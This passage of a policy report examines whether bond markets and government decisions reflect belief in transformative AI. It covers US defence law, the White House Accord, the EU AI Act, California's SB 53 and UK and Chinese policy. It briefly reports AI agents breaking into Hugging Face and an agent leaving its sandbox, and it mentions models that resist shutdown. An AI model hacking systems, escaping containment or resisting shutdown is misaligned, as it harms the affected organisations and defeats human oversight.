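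In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth from AI would bring the American government more tax revenue, making it safer to lend to, so investors would accept a lower yield. If they are right, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen after good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this in the price of five-year insurance.

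In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO combines two of these explanations, extra saving and healthier government finances, and expects AI to help bonds over the medium term. PIMCO earns its money from bonds and relies on Andrews and Farboodi's results, so its opinion isn't independent confirmation. It does show that a large investor is considering AI and interest rates together.

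Fear of a disaster that people survive would also affect interest rates differently from fear of extinction. If AI caused a depression, government bonds would still pay, and people would badly need the money, so investors who fear a depression have a reason to buy bonds that investors who fear extinction lack. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) is among the papers that apply this older idea about rare disasters to AI. Even if researchers could show that investors had become more afraid of AI, they would need to know which disaster investors feared to predict the effect on interest rates.

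### Who trades on these beliefs, and what else moves rates

Perhaps hardly anyone who trades bonds has thought about transformative AI, in which case bond prices reflect neither belief nor disbelief in it. The usual reply is that a few well-informed investors are enough to correct prices, because they can profit from everyone else's mistake. If the real yield on a thirty-year zero-coupon bond rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%. A fund that had borrowed and sold such bonds beforehand would make a great deal of money, and it could do so before AGI arrives, as soon as other investors change their minds.

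But that could take years. A fund manager who was right in 2023 about AI in 2035 might have lost her clients by 2026 if yields fell in the meantime. She also needs to be right about inequality and saving, since Maresca's model combines 11% growth with very low rates. The bet is therefore less attractive than it looks, and prices could stay wrong for a long time. Chow and colleagues allowed for this by listing market error as one of their two explanations for low rates.

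In early 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations for growth. Halperin discussed why on 31 March in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Other influences on interest rates can mask the effect of beliefs about AI or be mistaken for it. An ageing population that saves more for retirement could lower real rates by more than a 10% chance of rapid growth would raise them. Heavy government borrowing pushes rates up, and so does borrowing to build data centres, whether or not the builders believe in AGI. Andrews and Farboodi addressed some of this by adjusting for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and by comparing AI releases with central bank meetings and government bond auctions. The fall in long-term yields around good-news releases remained after both checks.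 Their sample ends in December 2025, so it does not cover how bond investors reacted to the stronger models and the escaped agents of 2026.

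## Policy decisions and what they assume about advanced AI

A government usually has to explain its laws. Executive orders open with a statement of purpose, statutes set out the duties they create, and ministers defend both in speeches. These explanations are useful evidence of what officials believe about advanced AI, although officials also choose them to win support.

### How to tell whether belief changed a decision

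Three questions help to separate a belief in advanced AI from the other reasons a government might have:

- Did the drafters name AI well beyond today's systems, or describe it clearly enough to recognise?
- Did the people who made the decision hold the belief beforehand?
- Would they probably have made the same decision without it, because of rivalry with another country, pressure from companies, public opinion or a recent incident?

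Suppose a minister has warned about superintelligence since 2023. In 2026, a month after criminals use AI to shut down a port, she persuades parliament to fund a testing laboratory. Her belief predates the attack and her bill mentions superintelligence, but many of her colleagues may have voted for the funding because of the attack. The best evidence that her belief mattered would be a feature of the laboratory that the attack doesn't explain. If half the staff study models that resist being turned off, her belief probably made a difference.

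### An AGI programme that became a committee

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress non-binding advice, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission also recommended that the government offer multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

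The commissioners clearly had AGI in mind, but their whole subject is rivalry with China, and the companies that would have received the contracts had an obvious financial interest in the proposal. Rivalry explains why the commissioners proposed a race, but it doesn't by itself explain why they chose AGI as the goal, since they could have asked for more chips or drones. Belief in AGI probably shaped that choice.

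Congress took a much smaller step. On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). By December, House and Senate negotiators had agreed to include such a committee in the annual defence act, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). They named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, though the text still mentioned AGI.

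The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs of the committee. The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It also has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how commanders could override an AI system. The act defines artificial intelligence but not AGI, so the committee has to decide when a system qualifies as AGI.

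The evidence for this provision is good on the first two questions, because Congress named AGI in the law and Rounds had named it more than four months earlier. On the third, it is mixed. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defense secretary in March 2026 about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026). *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts the committee among the group's policy successes. A committee also costs little, so legislators who doubted AGI would ever arrive had little reason to vote against the whole defense act over it.

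Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, which may limit what it achieves (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for setting it up, though the law doesn't require an announcement. If the committee started late, it might meet only three or four times before its report to Congress is due. Busy senior members could also hand the work to subordinates with less authority. But Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon has used such committees before to force action on neglected subjects, and that interest from even a few members of Congress could keep this one active.

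### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, three weeks after the defence act became law. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's slogan, "speed wins", and its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. Hegseth's staff evidently knew about the problem of imperfect alignment, which is behind many fears of losing control of AI, and judged delay to be worse.

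The Pentagon memo directs the department's own staff, and a later secretary could withdraw it. Its argument for speed doesn't depend on AGI, and rivalry with China is enough to explain the strategy. A general who expects only better chatbots could still want them before China's armed forces have them. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told senators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

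In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, reports in September 2026 that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. He says perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform launched.

Congress has set a slower timetable for checking these systems. Another section of the same defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major ones. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and purely experimental systems are excluded. A threshold based on the number of users makes sense for office software but is a poor fit for a single powerful agent. Basumallik and colleagues warn that it could leave out some of the most powerful systems, since the Pentagon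 might give them to only a few specialists.

### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document, which President Trump also signed, commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
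- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's only reference to legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

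The following dates show what came before and after it.

- July and September 2023. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies.
- December 2025. Trump ordered his administration to pursue a national framework in place of differing state AI laws. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry".
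- June 2026. Another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejected burdensome regulation but acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. It created a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains.
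- 9 to 16 July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which then disclosed the attack.
- Early September. Trump said he would set up an AI task force.
- 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea of slowing down.
- 20 September. Another OpenAI agent allegedly left its sandbox.
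- 22 September. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake.
- 23 September. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place.
- 29 September. Trump and the companies signed the accord. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".
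- 4 October. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

Despite the accord's title, the order signed that day suggests that the American government had not begun to plan for superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films.

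The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition that reflects the technology's growing capabilities. It also describes current systems as the start of a "new era of Super Intelligence", so its drafters thought AI was advancing rapidly. But Trump had publicity in mind too. He told an audience that morning that people shouldn't call the technology artificial because "it's very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

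The clearest official statement that AI could transform the economy came after the accord. In his 4 October post, Trump wrote that many people consider Super Intelligence "bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the Internet", according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. He attributed this view to others, and the post doesn't show that he believed it when he signed the accord, though he may have believed it for months.

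The year's incidents better explain part of the accord. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which nearly describes what happened at Hugging Face. Even this clause was only partly new, because the companies that made commitments to Biden in July 2023 had agreed to test models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves.

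According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Trump had preferred voluntary measures in June, before the break-in, and Vice-President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The incidents therefore don't explain why the accord is voluntary. The companies also stood to gain from the accord, which names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who checks its work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly wanted tighter rules than these, so industry interest doesn't fully explain the voluntary approach either.

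Most plausibly, the incidents and public anger helped determine the accord's timing and its clause on hacking, while an existing dislike of regulation determined its voluntary form. The sequence of events can be explained without a belief in AGI or superintelligence. But dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can confirm one. If a draft of the hacking clause from before July turned up, the break-in could not have inspired it. If notes from the White House meeting showed officials discussing how to control systems smarter than people, that would suggest such a belief played a larger role.

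The accord has since had some practical effect. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by that date. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the question is fair when companies pick and pay their own auditors.

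### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force with three other senior officials, all of whom have other jobs. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force set its term at 120 days, ending in February 2027. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees, on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Their work includes developing ways for AI laboratories to warn the government about breaches and hacks. The Department of Labor is responsible for effects on workers. This division of work suits cyberattacks and other problems the government already faces, and officials would want most of it even if AI stopped improving. An early-warning system would also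 be useful if a company lost control of a much more capable AI.

The force coordinates agencies and does not regulate companies. Clayton says the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), this task force absorbs a group the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The same body therefore prosecutes misuse of AI and opposes some state attempts to regulate it.

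### Racing and restraint

Clayton and Sanders both think advanced AI is extremely important, but they draw opposite conclusions. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." The fear is that a rival could gain a lead that nobody can close. Stanley said on 23 September that a slowdown would amount to unilateral disarmament. Sanders introduced his bill for a pause that same day, and has asked Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an international pause and a ban on superintelligence. The argument for restraint is that being first is worthless if the winner can't control the AI it has built.

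A simple calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides part. Give a score of +10 to an AGI that one's own country controls, −10 to one that a rival controls and −100 to one that nobody controls. Without a race, suppose that each country has an even chance of getting there first, and that there is a 5% chance that nobody can control the result. The expected score is then:

0.95 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) − 0.05 × 100 = −5

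If racing raises the country's chance of being first to 70% and the danger stays at 5%, the expected score improves to −1.2, so racing looks sensible. But haste may raise the danger, and once it passes about 8.7%, racing is worse than not racing. If an uncontrolled AGI scores −1,000 instead, that threshold falls to about 5.4%.

Two officials who expect AGI in the same year can disagree because one thinks rushing adds one percentage point of risk and the other thinks it adds ten. Stanley's objection applies to Sanders's bill, since an American law can't bind Chinese companies, but not to an agreement that the United States and China both keep and can verify.

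The American government has pursued both policies at once. On 16 November 2024, three days before the China commission proposed its AGI programme, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In late September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, Axios reported. Neither country accepted enforceable obligations, but they planned another exchange by November. The dialogue is weak evidence that either leader fears superintelligence, because governments worried only about stray cyberattacks would also want a way to communicate.

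### Binding rules in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act creates enforceable duties without using the term AGI. It applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model falls into this category by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

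The EU AI Act's introductory passages mention models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". European legislators therefore had some of the larger dangers in mind, even though they didn't predict AGI. They also tied the definition of systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models at any given time. The rules should therefore cover AGI without an amendment if a company builds it, and until then they will apply to the best models available.

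The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT made these models famous. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers. Those developers' interests therefore can't explain why the rules exist, although companies that build products on other firms' models had reason to want the developers to carry more of the regulatory burden. The release of ChatGPT and concern about more powerful successors are both plausible causes, and the dates are consistent with either.

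California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, after a model helps make a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. A legislator could support this law because they fear superintelligence or because they worry that a badly supervised agent might empty bank accounts.

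Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary of the autumn's decisions by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that shares many principles with the accord and the state laws. If it passes, some of the accord's promises could become legal duties.

### British testing and Chinese adoption

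The United Kingdom offers stronger evidence that belief affected policy. On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute in a speech about AI's dangers. He warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, though he called this an unlikely and extreme case. The institute's work on advanced models fits that concern, and no incident like the one at Hugging Face had yet occurred. But in April 2023 the government had already promised £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute, and the taskforce's original aims included building British capability in large models. Sunak's concern therefore explains the institute's purpose better than it explains its budget.

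In the same speech, Sunak argued against rushing to regulate, saying governments couldn't write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It kept the institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 had not introduced a frontier AI bill. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, so the absence of a law doesn't show that they dismiss the danger. The institute relies on companies' cooperation for access to their models and can't stop a release.

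China's best-known recent AI plan is mainly about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy directs ministries and provincial governments but is not a statute. Officials could adopt these targets to raise productivity in an ageing country, without holding any view on AGI.

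China's published plan is a reason to doubt the assumption, sometimes made by supporters of an American race to AGI, that China's government has staked everything on getting there first. It isn't proof, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly pursue AGI, and a government might keep its most ambitious military projects secret. An American official who wants to keep pace with the plan would put more effort into getting hospitals and factories to use AI than into a single huge training project.

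### Official words, money and duties

The table compares the language of these decisions with the resources and obligations behind them.

| Decision | Most advanced AI in view | Money and staff | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China commission's proposal | AGI | Requested from Congress | None |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | AGI | None of its own | The Pentagon must report to Congress |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Frontier models | Existing departments | Instructions to staff |
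| White House Accord | Frontier models | Companies hire their own auditors | Voluntary promises |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI of any kind, under a new name | Officials with other jobs | None for companies |
| EU AI Act | The most capable models of the day | EU and national regulators | Testing and incident reports, with fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Superintelligence, in Sunak's speech | £100 million at the outset | None for companies |
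| California's SB 53 | Models that evade control | State officials | Safety plans and incident reports, with penalties |
| China's AI Plus | Widely used AI agents | Ministries and provinces | Targets for officials |

None of the decisions that refer to AGI or superintelligence places an enforceable duty on an AI company. The EU and California do impose such duties, but they define them by computing power, capabilities and harm, partly because AGI is so hard to define in legal text. A count of official texts that contain "AGI" or "superintelligence" would miss the rules most likely to restrict a developer, and since September 2026 it would also include routine American paperwork about chatbots.

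The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but the office's mission and existing programmes stayed the same (Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026)). Staffing is more informative than the name. Congress's auditors found that a Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). The Pentagon's report on AGI, which must include a public version, is due on 31 January 2027. Congress asked that it cover the money, staff and infrastructure that advanced AI would require.
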